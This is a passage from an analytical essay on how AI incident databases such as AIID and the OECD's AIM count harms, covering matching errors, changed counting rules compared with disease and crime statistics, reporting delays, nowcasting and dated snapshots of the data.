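The count model can be turned around. If the number of reports and both error rates are known, the number of real events behind a total is

N = (C − Rs) ÷ (1 − g − s)

It gives 100 events in both years when applied to the totals of 115 and 175 above. An analyst can estimate *s* and *g* by drawing a random sample of reports for each year and having people decide, without seeing the software's choice, whether each report belongs to an event already in the file. Each year needs its own sample because the error rates can change. The OECD replaced AIM's method in November 2024, for example, and even a fixed method can err more often as the mix of events changes.

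The samples need to be large. If a check of 200 repeat reports finds that 20 wrongly opened a record, the estimate of *s* is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 6 to 14. For the year with 900 reports, that range gives between 59 and 137 events. Checking 2,000 repeat reports narrows it to between 87 and 112. Years with the most reports need the largest samples, because the formula multiplies any error in *s* by the number of reports.

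Doidge and Harron list checks that take less work. One is to run the matching on pairs that cannot match, such as two crashes on the same day in different cities, so any pair that gets merged is a known false match. Another is to look for implausible links, such as a patient who is in two hospitals at once, though they warn that these are usually only a small part of the false links. The false chain of deletions in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' data stood out because of its length, but a false chain of posts from a single week would have looked normal. Where no error rates exist, Doidge and Harron think a best case and a worst case are often enough.

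Running the same reports through stricter and looser matching rules gives such a range without any labelling. In the invented figures below, the strict rule merges only reports that are almost certainly about the same event (*s* = 0.2, *g* = 0.01), the middle rule is the one used above, and the loose rule merges readily (*s* = 0.02, *g* = 0.2). Year 1 has 100 events and 300 reports.

| Rule | Year 1 total | Year 2 if only coverage triples | Year 2 if events rise by half |
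|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 139 | 259 (+86%) | 208.5 (+50%) |
| Middle | 115 | 175 (+52%) | 172.5 (+50%) |
| Loose | 84 | 96 (+14%) | 126 (+50%) |

When the number of events increases and coverage per event stays the same, all three rules show the same growth. When only coverage increases, looser rules show less growth. A rise that falls from 86 to 14 per cent under a looser rule therefore probably consists largely of missed matches. The test is less conclusive in a fast-growing file, where a loose rule also merges a growing share of separate events and can flatten a real rise. Only the hand-checked samples can then separate the two explanations.

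Outsiders can run these checks on the AIID, which publishes complete copies of its data. AIM offers no bulk download, and its website exports at most 100 results at a time.

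## What disease and crime statistics show about changed definitions

Hand-checked samples can correct a trend for matching errors as long as the counting rules stay the same. When the rules change, the total can jump or drop even if editors and software match every report correctly. Statisticians call this a *series break*. Health agencies and police forces have dealt with series breaks for decades, and in several cases have measured how much of a reported rise came from a new rule.

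Most breaks in disease statistics come from a change in the *case definition*, the criteria a surveillance system uses to decide what counts as a case. Agencies usually change the definition for a good reason, having learned that the old criteria miss people.

### AIDS cases double in a year

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys immune cells. Before 1993, American health departments reported an infected adult as an AIDS case once they had one of a list of illnesses that occur when the immune system is failing. On 1 January 1993 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, added three illnesses to the list. It also added a blood test criterion, which counted infected people with fewer than 200 CD4+ immune cells per microlitre of blood as AIDS cases even without a listed illness.

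Reported AIDS cases in the United States rose 111 per cent, from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993, after CDC expanded its case definition, according to the agency's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*. CDC knew which criteria each case met, so it could count cases under the old and new criteria separately. The new criteria accounted for 55,432 cases, nine in ten of them based on a blood test alone. The other 48,068 met the old definition, 2 per cent fewer than the year before.

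The split does not exactly reproduce the old series. Once a doctor has reported a patient because of a blood test, nobody has to report the patient again if an illness from the old list develops, so the old-definition count misses some cases. Follow-up of patients reported early can also add cases to that count by detecting illnesses that doctors would have missed. CDC therefore warned that 48,068 was not a precise measure of the number of cases that would have been reported under the old rule.

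The jump was also temporary, because the new definition counted conditions diagnosed in earlier years. Of the cases reported in 1993, 56 per cent had been diagnosed before that year. As health departments worked through this backlog, quarterly reports fell from 33,875 in the first quarter to 18,957 in the fourth. In the first nine months of 1994 they reported 63,101 cases, 28 per cent fewer than in the same months of 1993. A chart that began in 1993 would have made the epidemic appear to be shrinking.

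CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* describes how the agency made case counts comparable by estimating when each person reported on the basis of a blood test would have met the old definition. A study of HIV patients had measured how long people with a given cell count took to develop a listed illness, and the median was 19 months. CDC used those times to estimate a later diagnosis date for each blood-test case, added the illnesses that doctors had observed, and adjusted for late reports. This gave about 60,000 cases in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, a rise of 3 per cent.

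The small overall rise hid differences between groups. Estimated cases fell by 1 per cent among gay and bisexual men, but rose by 8 per cent among people who injected drugs and by 23 per cent among those infected through heterosexual contact. In the raw figures, cases in the last group also grew faster than in the others, but by 130 per cent. The estimates depend on a model, and some patients would have died before developing a listed illness. CDC calculated that correcting for these deaths, and for illnesses that doctors left out of their reports, might add 2 per cent to the 1992 estimate and 3 per cent to the 1993 estimate, which would barely change the trend.

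### Seven definitions in seven weeks

China repeatedly changed its definition of a COVID-19 case. On 12 February 2020, the World Health Organization's daily bulletin, *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020), listed 2,022 new confirmed cases in China. Overnight, Hubei, the province around Wuhan, reported 14,840 new cases. Doctors had diagnosed 13,332 of them from symptoms and chest images, without laboratory confirmation. Chinese officials said in a daily briefing that counting these patients would get them standard treatment sooner.

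WHO left the 13,332 cases out "for consistency" and reported 1,820 new cases. Including them would have given 15,152. Depending on the rule, new cases in China had either fallen by 10 per cent in a day or risen more than sevenfold. WHO also asked China when these patients had fallen ill and whether some had already been counted as suspected cases, since a backlog is a poor measure of new cases on a single day. From 14 February WHO printed the two kinds of case in separate columns, so readers could follow either series.

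Earlier changes to the case definition had distorted the epidemic curve more than that jump did, but drew less notice. In *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020) counted seven versions of the Chinese definition between 15 January and 3 March. Version 1 required a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia, and a full genome sequence of the virus. Version 2 accepted a PCR test, which is much quicker than sequencing, and dropped the requirement that antibiotics had failed. Version 4 accepted links to other places with cases and required fewer clinical signs. Version 5 added the category of clinical diagnosis for Hubei.

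To separate the definitions from the epidemic, the researchers assumed that infections grew at a steady exponential rate until the lockdowns of 23 January, and that each new version raised the share of infections that became recorded cases. Before the lockdowns, this means roughly

ln(cases on day *t*) = constant + ln(share detected under the current version) + *rt*

where *r* is the daily growth rate. On a logarithmic chart, a new definition moves the line up by a step and the epidemic sets its slope. Anyone who draws one straight line through the steps gets a slope that is too steep.

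Version 2 of China's COVID-19 case definition raised the share of infections detected by an estimated 7.1-fold, version 4 by a further 2.8-fold and version 5 by another 4.2-fold, a combined increase of more than 80-fold. Without an adjustment for these changes, estimated growth in Wuhan before the lockdown was 15 per cent a day, with cases doubling every 4.5 days. With the adjustment, it was 8 per cent a day, with cases doubling every 8.7 days. If version 5 had applied throughout and there had been enough tests, China would have reported an estimated 232,000 cases by 20 February instead of 55,508.

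The estimate of 232,000 has a range of 161,000 to 359,000, and part of the increase may not be due to the changed definitions. Laboratory capacity was expanding at the same time, and more testing would also have raised the share of infections detected. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that changes in testing can have a similar effect, but their model has no separate term for it. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the early growth rates were too high than of the exact effect of each change in definition.

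### A checkbox adopted state by state

A break can also be spread over so many years that it looks like a trend. In 2003 the United States added a checkbox to its standard death certificate to show whether the person who died was pregnant or recently had been. CDC's *Maternal Mortality* explains that states adopted the new certificate at different times between 2003 and 2017.

Suppose the true rate of maternal death stays at 10 per 100,000 births, and the checkbox doubles the recorded rate in every state that adopts it. If an equal share of the country adopts it each year for 15 years, the recorded national rate rises from 10 to 20, or by about 5 per cent a year, without a sudden jump in any year.

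The actual recorded maternal death rate rose by more than that, from 9.65 deaths per 100,000 live births around 2000 to 32.9 in 2021, according to CDC data reported in *Weekly Checkup*, a newsletter from the think tank American Action Forum. Because 2021 was a pandemic year, the later figure overstates the long-run rise even without the effect of the checkbox. Some of the ticks were wrong, and hundreds of people aged 70 or older were recorded as pregnant, according to the medical magazine Contemporary OB/GYN (2024). The National Center for Health Statistics, the part of CDC that compiles death records, then recommended restrictions on the use of the checkbox, but the recorded rate kept rising from 2018 to 2021.

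Justin Brandt of New York University and his co-authors recalculated the maternal death rate without relying on the pregnancy checkbox. Their rate barely rose, from 10.2 deaths per 100,000 births in 1999–2002 to 10.4 in 2018–2021, according to HealthDay's *Maternal Deaths Overestimated With Reliance on Pregnancy Checkbox*. Deaths from direct causes, such as haemorrhage in childbirth, fell from 7.05 to 5.82 per 100,000, so deaths from other causes must have risen by slightly more than that.

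How much of the rise was real depends on how many genuine maternal deaths are missed when the checkbox is ignored. In 2018–2021, officials identified 38 per cent of direct maternal deaths and 87 per cent of indirect ones, in which pregnancy worsens another illness such as heart disease, because of the checkbox. Some of these were errors, but others were genuine cases in which the doctor ticked the box and did not mention pregnancy elsewhere on the certificate. If doctors came to rely on the box, as they did on the blood test for AIDS, the recalculated rate, which ignores the box, would miss more deaths in the later period and could hide a real increase. Brandt's comparison shows that most of the recorded rise came from the checkbox, but it is weaker evidence that the true rate stayed level.

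### One crime per victim

Until April 1998, police in England and Wales recorded one crime per incident. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, then moved closer to "one crime per victim", according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament's proceedings. If a man attacked three people in a bar, the police would now tend to record three crimes. The ministry also began counting 24 more offences, including common assault and drug possession.

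For the first year, 1998/99, the Home Office published totals under both sets of rules. Keenan, in *Great Expectations*, a critique of the reform, gives them:

| | 1997/98, old rules | 1998/99, old rules | 1998/99, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded crime | 4,545,337 | 4,481,817 | 5,109,104 |
| Violent crime | 256,070 | 230,756 | 502,793 |

Depending on whether the old or new counting rules were used, recorded crime fell by 1.4 per cent or rose by 12 per cent, and violent crime fell by a tenth or almost doubled. Keenan objected that the new figures still did not count victims. A person repeatedly victimised by the same offender could still appear only once, and drug possession has no victim.

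In April 2002 the police changed their practice again, under a National Crime Recording Standard. Many forces had recorded a crime only once officers were satisfied that it had happened, and they now had to rely more on the victim's account. Simmons and Dodd (2003), in *Crime in England and Wales*, estimated that this added 10 per cent to the year's total, including 23 per cent to violence against the person but only 3 per cent to domestic burglary, which police had already recorded fairly completely. Recorded crime rose by 7 per cent in 2002/03, but fell by 3 per cent after adjustment for the new standard.

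England and Wales also had an independent measure, the British Crime Survey, which asked a large sample of adults each year whether they had been victims of crime, reported to the police or not. It showed a fall of 2 per cent in 2002/03, close to the adjusted police figure.

Over a longer period, the adjusted police figures no longer agreed with the survey. The two changes together multiplied the recorded total by about 1.14 × 1.10 = 1.25. The police recorded 4.5 million crimes in 1997/98 and just under 5.9 million in 2002/03, a rise of about 30 per cent. Dividing the later total by 1.25 reduces the rise to about 4 per cent. A minister told Parliament that, like for like, recorded crime had been "broadly unchanged", according to Hansard's *Recorded Crime*. The survey showed a fall of 25 per cent between 1997 and 2002/03.

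Some of that gap exists because the survey left out crimes against shops and children, as well as victimless offences. But police had also been recording a consistently rising share of reported crimes since 1995, years before the new standard, while the share of crimes that victims reported hardly changed. Correcting for the two dated rule changes cannot remove the effect of this gradual change in police practice between them.

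### Repairing a broken series

The most direct repair is to count one period under both rules, which is called *bridging*. The two totals give a ratio:

comparability ratio = total under the new rule ÷ total under the old rule, for the same period

When health statisticians move to a new revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of codes for causes of death, they recode a set of death certificates already coded under the old revision. For each cause, they then divide the number of deaths under the new codes by the number under the old ones. A ratio of 1.2 for a disease means that the same certificates yield 20 per cent more deaths from it under the new codes.

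For crime in 1998/99, the ratio of the count under the new rules to the count under the old rules is 5,109,104 ÷ 4,481,817, or 1.14. Multiplying the 1997/98 total by this ratio gives 5.18 million, an estimate of what the police would have recorded that year under the new rules. The 1998/99 total of 5.11 million is 1.4 per cent lower than this estimate, which matches the fall under the old rules.

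The ratio works only for the category it was calculated for. Multiplying the 256,070 violent crimes of 1997/98 by 1.14 gives about 292,000, which would make the next year's 502,793 look like a rise of 72 per cent. The ratio for violent crime is 2.18, which shows a fall of a tenth. The effect of the new AIDS definition also varied. The new criteria accounted for 71 per cent of the 1993 cases in Colorado and 35 per cent in North Carolina, so a national ratio would have been misleading for both states.

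A ratio also needs enough data and enough time. The Home Office calculated its old-rules totals for 1998/99 from samples too small to give meaningful figures for single police forces. Some forces were still adapting a year later. The Home Office's *Criminal Statistics England and Wales 1999* (2000) tentatively attributes part of a further 16 per cent rise in violence against the person in 1999/00 to a delayed reaction to the rules. A ratio based on the first year alone would have missed that part of the rise.

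Statisticians can mark a break in a series even when they can't measure its effect. The main chart in the Home Office's *Crime in England and Wales 2009/10* shows recorded crime as three separate series, with breaks in 1998 and 2002, beside one continuous series for the survey. Marking the breaks takes little effort and stops readers from mistaking the effect of new counting rules for a trend, although they still can't tell how large that effect is. A single set of marks would not have worked for the pregnancy checkbox, which needed a different mark for each state.

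Recoding old records is more thorough, but it depends on what those records contain. Nobody could apply the checkbox rule to certificates that had no checkbox. Brandt and his co-authors instead applied a narrower rule to both periods. Researchers who recode usually have to choose a rule that the poorer set of records can support.

An independent survey avoids the problem of recording rules, but it can miss new kinds of harm if its questions stay fixed. In 2009/10 the British Crime Survey's main count still left out payment card fraud. Separate questions showed that the share of card users who had been victims rose from 3.4 to 6.4 per cent in the three years to 2008/09, while overall survey crime was far below its 1995 peak. Police figures were also incomplete, with 27,139 recorded card frauds against 2.7 million fraudulent transactions counted by the card industry. If statisticians had never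 changed a rule or a question, they would have had a smooth series that covered the crimes of the 1980s and increasingly missed newer ones. England and Wales keep both the survey and police records, and the Office for National Statistics compares them in its *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026).

### A bridge for the AI databases

The OECD replaced both AIM's definition of an incident and its software in November 2024, and AIID's editors issued Version 2 of their guide in October 2026. Neither organisation appears to have counted the same period under both its old and new rules and published the results.

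For AIM, a bridge study would start with all the news clusters that Event Registry collected over several months, including those that either method would reject. The OECD would run the old classifier and the new language models on the same clusters, group both sets of results the same way, and publish a ratio for each type of harm. Its re-annotation of old entries cannot provide that ratio, because it covers only events AIM already held.

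Invented figures show how large such a test must be. Suppose the two methods examine the same 1,000 clusters. The old one finds 200 incidents and the new one 260, and 180 are common to both. The ratio is 260 ÷ 200 = 1.30. Its uncertainty depends on the clusters where the methods disagree, 20 that only the old one accepts and 80 that only the new one does:

standard error of ln(ratio) = √((20 + 80) ÷ (200 × 260)) = 0.044

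This gives a 95 per cent range of about 1.19 to 1.42. If AIM's total had risen by 50 per cent across the change, the rise under a constant rule would be about 15 per cent, with a range of 6 to 26 per cent. A sample ten times as large would narrow that range to between 12 and 19 per cent. Software can easily process 10,000 clusters, provided somebody has kept the old classifier. If the OECD next adopts a newer model and OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o before anyone has run the two side by side, nobody will be able to make this comparison afterwards.

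AIID's break is harder to date, because Version 2 partly wrote down what the editors were already doing. Comparing the two versions would miss the gradual change in editors' habits, much as the ratios for 1998 and 2002 missed the drift in police recording. It would be better for two editors to sort a random sample of reports from each year under Version 2, without seeing the existing records. Each year would then have its own ratio of the new count to the published one. The samples would have to include reports that editors had rejected, or the ratios would miss events that count only under Version 2. AIID's small staff might manage a few hundred reports a year, enough to detect a large break but not one of 5 per cent.

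Editors could handle future changes with less work. CDC knew whether each AIDS case met the old criteria, and WHO put the clinically diagnosed cases in their own column. An editor could similarly tick a field to show whether a new record would have qualified under the previous guide. The old series would then continue beside the new one, but it would have the weakness that CDC found, because an editor who has already recorded a fraud campaign may never look for the single event that the old guide would have required.

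### No test, no population and no fixed product

When a changed case definition made Hubei's total jump, WHO could continue publishing laboratory-confirmed cases. AI incident databases have no comparable count, because no test can show that an AI system caused a harm. The nearest equivalent is a count of decisions that someone else makes under a stable rule, such as judges' findings that filings contain invented citations. Changes to an editor's guide would not affect this count, but it would cover only a few kinds of harm. It would also rise if judges began to look harder, just as the Chinese laboratory count grew with the number of tests.

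Crime surveys work because statisticians can draw a random sample from a known population of households. A survey could ask the same households whether a cloned voice had tricked them out of money, which would be a valuable check on the databases' fraud totals. But it would miss people who never learned that the voice was artificial, or that an algorithm had turned down their loan. Household surveys also can't measure rare harms. The British survey interviewed more than 45,000 people in 2009/10, and the Home Office still considered gun and knife crime too uncommon for it to measure reliably. AIID's search results contained six records of wrongful arrests after face recognition in a year, too few for any household survey to detect.

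The last difficulty concerns how long a ratio stays valid. CDC could apply a delay of 19 months, measured in earlier patients, to the cases of 1993 because the disease had not changed much in between. An AI product can change greatly under the same name, and the mix of harms changes with it. Suppose an old rule left out deliberate misuse and a new rule includes it:

| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
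| Harmful events | 100 | 200 |
| Of which deliberate misuse | 10 | 80 |
| Total under the old rule | 90 | 120 |
| Total under the new rule | 100 | 200 |

A database that switched rules between 2020 and 2024 without correcting for the change would show a rise from 90 to 200 events, or 122 per cent, when the true rise is 100 per cent. An analyst who bridges the two rules only in 2024 gets a ratio of 1.67. Applying that ratio to 2020 gives 150 events and a rise of only 33 per cent, which is further from the true rise than the uncorrected figure. Bridging both years avoids this error because the ratio for 2020 is only 1.11. Using separate ratios for misuse and accidents also avoids it, provided that the old rule found at least some cases of each.

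## How late reports and revisions change past years

A yearly total also keeps changing after the year ends, because editors add events from past years, correct dates and occasionally remove records. A total for 2024 therefore depends on the date it was looked up.

The year a chart assigns to an incident depends on whether the chart uses the *event date*, the *report date* or the *creation date* of the record. Whether the incident appears at all also depends on the *download date*, when a researcher copied the data to draw the chart.

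### Choosing the date of an incident

AIID charts normally use a field called the incident date. Atherton and McGregor want it to be as close to the harm as the sources allow. Editors use the first of these dates that they can establish:

1. the date of the harmful event
2. in an ongoing episode, the date harm first occurred
3. in a series of connected acts, the earliest one they can identify
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, with a note explaining the choice
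5. the first public report of the harm
6. the publication date of the source on which the record rests

A lawsuit filed in January 2026 alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a Colorado man's suicide. Editors knew when he died, so they dated the incident 2 November 2025. If they had known only the filing date, the fourth rule would have counted the incident in 2026.

Another record from the same batch covers deepfake images of the Irish broadcaster Gráinne Seoige that circulated during Ireland's 2024 general election campaign. Its incident date is 16 February 2025, which probably comes from a later report, and Atherton lists it among the records that AIID added between February and April 2026. A chart would show the episode in 2024, 2025 or 2026, depending on whether it used the event date, AIID's incident date or the record's creation date.

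The dates of long episodes can shift by more. One record, dated 13 July 2026, concerns a four-year catfishing campaign against a Welsh teenager in which the perpetrator reportedly used AI-generated images. If the perpetrator used them from the start, the second rule would date the record to 2022 or earlier.

Some dates are also less exact than they look. Of the 148 records that AIID added from May to July 2026, 144 have a date in Atherton's list, and 18 of those fall on the first of a month, compared with about five expected by chance. For the other 13 or so, the editor probably knew only the month or the year. These inexact dates have little effect on yearly totals but can create false peaks in a daily or weekly chart.

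### Three editions of the AI Index

Recent editions of the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), give AIID's total for the year just ended. *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024), a chapter of the 2024 edition, reported 123 incidents for 2023, up 32.3 per cent, which implies 93 for 2022. The next year, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025) reported 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4 per cent. That implies 149 for 2023, 26 more than the previous edition had reported. *Responsible AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported 362 for 2025, up from 233 for 2024.

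| Edition | Newest year | Year before | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 (2023) | 93 (2022) | +32% |
| 2025 | 233 (2024) | 149 (2023) | +56% |
| 2026 | 362 (2025) | 233 (2024) | +55% |

The growth from 2023 to 2024 is 56 per cent using the revised 2023 figure of 149, but 89 per cent using the first-published figure of 123.

The 56 per cent compares 2023, whose total editors had been adding to for another twelve months, with 2024, which had only just ended. If the 2024 total later grew by 21 per cent, as the 2023 total had, it would reach 282, and growth from 149 would be 89 per cent after all. First-published figures avoid this mismatch because Stanford counts both years about equally soon after they end.

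First totals for different years are comparable only if editors are equally far behind each time. Atherton reported in February 2025 that editors had worked through much of their initial backlog by around November 2024. The first total for 2024 was therefore probably more complete than the first total for 2023, and the true growth probably lies between the two figures.

In the 2026 edition, the total for 2024 is still 233. Stanford probably repeated its earlier figure, though the total may not have changed in a year. From February to July 2026 alone, AIID's editors added 14 incidents dated 2024, which would bring that year to at least 247 unless they removed or redated others.

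The total for 2025 has changed more. Between February and April 2026, editors added 33 incidents dated 2025, and between May and July they added another 41. The source line of Stanford's chart gives only a year, so it doesn't show how many of the first 33 are already in the chart's total of 362. By the end of July 2026, the total for 2025 was probably between 403 and 436.

The 2023 edition used AIAAIC's data, which showed a 26-fold increase from 2012 to 2021. It left out 2022 because AIAAIC takes a long time to verify entries and final figures were not yet available, according to The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023). Leaving out an incomplete year is sound, but few readers want a report on AI whose data end more than a year before publication.

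### Why the newest months look quiet

Epidemiologists call the time between an event and its appearance in the data the *reporting delay*. A patient may see a doctor a few days after falling ill, and the doctor's report takes more time to reach the health agency. Counts of new cases for the latest weeks are therefore too low, and an epidemic that is still growing can seem to have peaked.

The delays at AIID often last months. The table sorts the 257 records from Atherton's two roundups for February to July 2026 by their incident dates.

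| Incident date | Added Feb–Apr 2026 | Added May–Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May–Jul 2026 | – | 56 |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | 45 | 28 |
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 28 | 17 |
| Aug–Oct 2025 | 9 | 11 |
| May–Jul 2025 | 8 | 13 |
| Earlier | 19 | 19 |
| No date listed | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

In both February to April and May to July, fewer than half of the new records concerned events from the same three months. At the end of April, the count for February to April was 45 incidents. At the end of July, the count for May to July was 56, 24 per cent higher. But by then the count for February to April had grown to 73, so a chart made at the end of July would have shown a fall of 23 per cent.

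Surfshark, which sells privacy software, may have mistaken a reporting delay for a trend in *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* (2024). It downloaded AIID's data on 16 January 2024, counted 54, 33, 14 and 22 incidents in the four quarters of 2023, and concluded that companies seemed to be taking measures to prevent incidents.

Surfshark's quarterly counts for 2023 add up to 123, but the later figure is 149, so AIID had since gained 26 incidents. Even if all 26 belonged to the second half of the year, that half would have 62 incidents against 87 in the first, and the fall would be 29 per cent instead of 59. The remaining fall could reflect fewer harms, less press interest or events that nobody had yet recorded, and AIID's totals alone can't show that companies had become more careful.

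Late reports affect AIM much less, because its software adds entries within days and seems to date them by the news coverage, even when the harm happened earlier. Stanford HAI's chart of AIM's incidents peaks at 435 in January 2026, the last month shown, where a chart of AIID's incidents would normally dip.

### Estimating what is still to come

Since delays tend to follow a pattern, epidemiologists can estimate how many reports are missing, a method called *nowcasting*. They start with periods old enough that few new reports still arrive, and work out what share of the total had come in after three months, six months and so on. Then they divide each recent count by the share that usually arrives by that age:

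estimated final total = records so far ÷ share normally recorded by that age

Suppose that 40 per cent of a quarter's incidents are usually on file when the quarter ends, 65 per cent three months later, 80 per cent after six months and 90 per cent after nine. With these invented figures, a database's count on 31 December might look like this:

| Quarter | Records so far | Share normally recorded | Estimated final total |
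|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar | 72 | 90% | 80 |
| Apr–Jun | 72 | 80% | 90 |
| Jul–Sep | 65 | 65% | 100 |
| Oct–Dec | 44 | 40% | 110 |

The raw counts fall by 39 per cent from the first quarter to the last, while the estimates rise by 38 per cent.

The estimate for the last quarter is the least certain. Even if the 40 per cent is exactly right on average, chance variation in which reports arrive early gives a range of roughly 85 to 135. If editors have become faster and 50 per cent of incidents are now on file when a quarter ends, the estimate drops from 110 to 88, and the last quarter no longer shows a rise.

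Recent data also make delays look shorter than they are. A record created in July 2026 for an event in 2026 cannot have a delay of more than seven months, and events from 2026 that take two years to surface aren't in the data yet. An analyst who calculated the shares from such records would overestimate how complete the newest months are. Epidemiologists call this *right truncation* and either correct for it or use only older periods.

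AIID's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a recent count will grow. When the February to April period ended, AIID had 45 incidents on file for it, 62 per cent of the 73 on file three months later. If the same share holds for May to July, the 56 incidents on file at the end of July should have grown to about 91 by the end of October. One pair of periods is a weak basis for an estimate, and 91 would not be a final total, since the table shows that editors also add events from more than a year earlier.

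A simpler alternative is to count, for every year, only the incidents that editors recorded within a fixed time of the event, such as twelve months. This method needs no estimate of the missing reports, but it leaves out the most recent year and still assumes that editors work at a steady pace.

### Backlogs and searches of old cases

The pace at which editors record incidents does change. Suppose 100 incidents happen every year. In year 1, a database's editors have time to record only 60. In year 2, a volunteer joins, and the team records all 100 of that year's incidents and the 40 left over from year 1. In year 3, the volunteer leaves, and the editors again record only 60.

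| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Records created during the year | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| That year's incidents on file when it ends | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Incidents on file at the end of year 3 | 100 | 100 | 60 |

Counting by creation date gives a rise of 133 per cent followed by a fall of 57 per cent. The totals first published at the end of each year rise by 67 per cent and then fall by 40 per cent. A chart drawn at the end of year 3 is flat at first and then falls. The harm itself has not changed, and the fall in this chart will disappear if somebody clears the new backlog.

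Searching for old cases has a similar effect on past years. In early 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe for incidents that AIID had missed. Of the ten incidents dated 2024 that AIID added from February to April, seven came from Croatia and Bulgaria, mostly fake medical adverts that used the faces of local doctors and celebrities. The search raised the total for 2024, which makes the increase from 2024 to 2025 look smaller.

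The later Kosovo search added six records dated 2025 and nine dated 2026, eight of them from May to July. Without those eight, the count for May to July would have been 48 instead of 56, and the rise over February to April, with both periods compared at the same age, would have been 7 per cent instead of 24. Leaving them out would not make the trend more accurate, because the videos did circulate before Kosovo's election in June. But similar videos before elections elsewhere may have gone unrecorded because no editor looked for them.

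Revisions can also lower a total. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to reconsider a record, and remove it if necessary, when later reporting undermines the claim that AI played a part, for example because a forensic report turns out to be a forgery. If a later copy of the database has 14 more incidents for 2024 than an earlier one, the 14 is therefore the number of incidents added minus the number removed.

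### Dated snapshots

Surfshark counted 121 incidents for 2023, while Stanford's AI Index reported 123 in its 2024 edition and 149 in its 2025 edition. A reader who sees two of these figures in different articles can't tell whether one is a mistake unless both articles give the date of the data. Surfshark gives the date it downloaded the data, but the AI Index's charts do not.

Copies of a chart can also become outdated as the source data change. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes the AI Index series, with a warning that figures for past years keep changing. An archived version from March 2026 still used figures from April 2025. AIID's editors had added 209 records in the six months to January 2026 alone. Atherton described some of those from August to October as belated, and Atherton's next roundup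 included an event from 2020.

Anyone who reports a trend should therefore cite at least a *snapshot*, a copy of the database from a stated day, and specify whether the chart uses incident dates or creation dates. The snapshot has to remain available, because the live site will have changed by the time anyone checks the trend.

Several snapshots are more useful than one. A researcher with copies from January 2024, 2025 and 2026 can compare yearly totals at the same age and see how much the totals for older years have grown. The researcher can then estimate what share of a year's incidents has been recorded by a given age, which nowcasting requires. Forecasting questions about yearly totals also need to name a snapshot, because the correct answer can change after the question closes.

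## How the reported rise changes when the same harm is recounted

Late records and corrected dates change a year's total by tens of incidents, but the totals are usually cited for a much larger claim, that AI harm is rising fast. Stanford's 2026 AI Index supports this claim with AIID's 55 per cent rise, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and AIM's monthly peak of 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. The Index describes "a consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents" in both databases.

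Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* repeats both figures and attributes the rise to the broader presence of AI systems in everyday settings. TechRound (2026) cites a different total for 2025 from the news site Cybernews, which went through AIID's entries and counted 346. That total would make the rise 48 per cent.

Newer figures are higher still. AIM was adding about 28 incidents and hazards a day in November 2026. If incidents still made up 63 per cent of entries, as they did in the spring, that is roughly 540 incidents a month, a quarter above January's peak. At AIID, the incident numbers in Atherton's roundups and on the home page of the AI Incident Database show how quickly editors have created records:

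| Period | New records | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Aug–Oct 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–Jul 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| Aug–mid-Nov 2026 | 210 | 60 |

The number of records created per month rose by more than three quarters in about a year. These include records of older events, so the figures aren't comparable to Stanford's count of 362, which is based on incident dates.

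### Two readings of the rise

People who take the rise at face value have good reasons. ChatGPT grew from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and more use gives more chances for harm. The tools also became more capable. Booth (2026) notes in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a *TIME* article, that deepfake incidents multiplied as deepfakes became more realistic and easier to make. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a large cyberattack that had used its coding assistant. Since most harm never reaches a database, the true level is surely higher than any of the totals. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, the existing data show "an exponential increase".

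The other reading is that press attention and counting explain much of the rise. This fits the note on the OECD's *AIM* website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, but also called the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms".

Both readings can be true, since wider use can raise the amount of harm while extra coverage raises the number of records even faster. The amount of harm can also differ greatly from the number of records, as an event in late December 2025 shows. An update to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, let users make sexualised images of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour, which would be about 160,000 a day. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and Britain's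 media regulator opened an investigation.

AIM's count peaked in the month of this scandal. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so each government's response could have become a separate entry, and some of the 435 entries may be duplicates of this kind. This is a guess, because Stanford's chart does not break the month down. Even if AIM made 50 entries out of the scandal, the count would give almost no idea of how many people the images harmed.

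### Some categories fell

If journalists had simply paid more attention to everything that goes wrong with AI, every type of incident should have risen. Booth reports a breakdown of AIID's records in which some types fell:

| Type of incident | Reported trend |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation | Up eightfold since 2022 |
| Human–computer interaction, including delusions linked to chatbots | Up in 2025 |
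| AI-generated misinformation | Down in 2025 |
| Discrimination | Down in 2025 |

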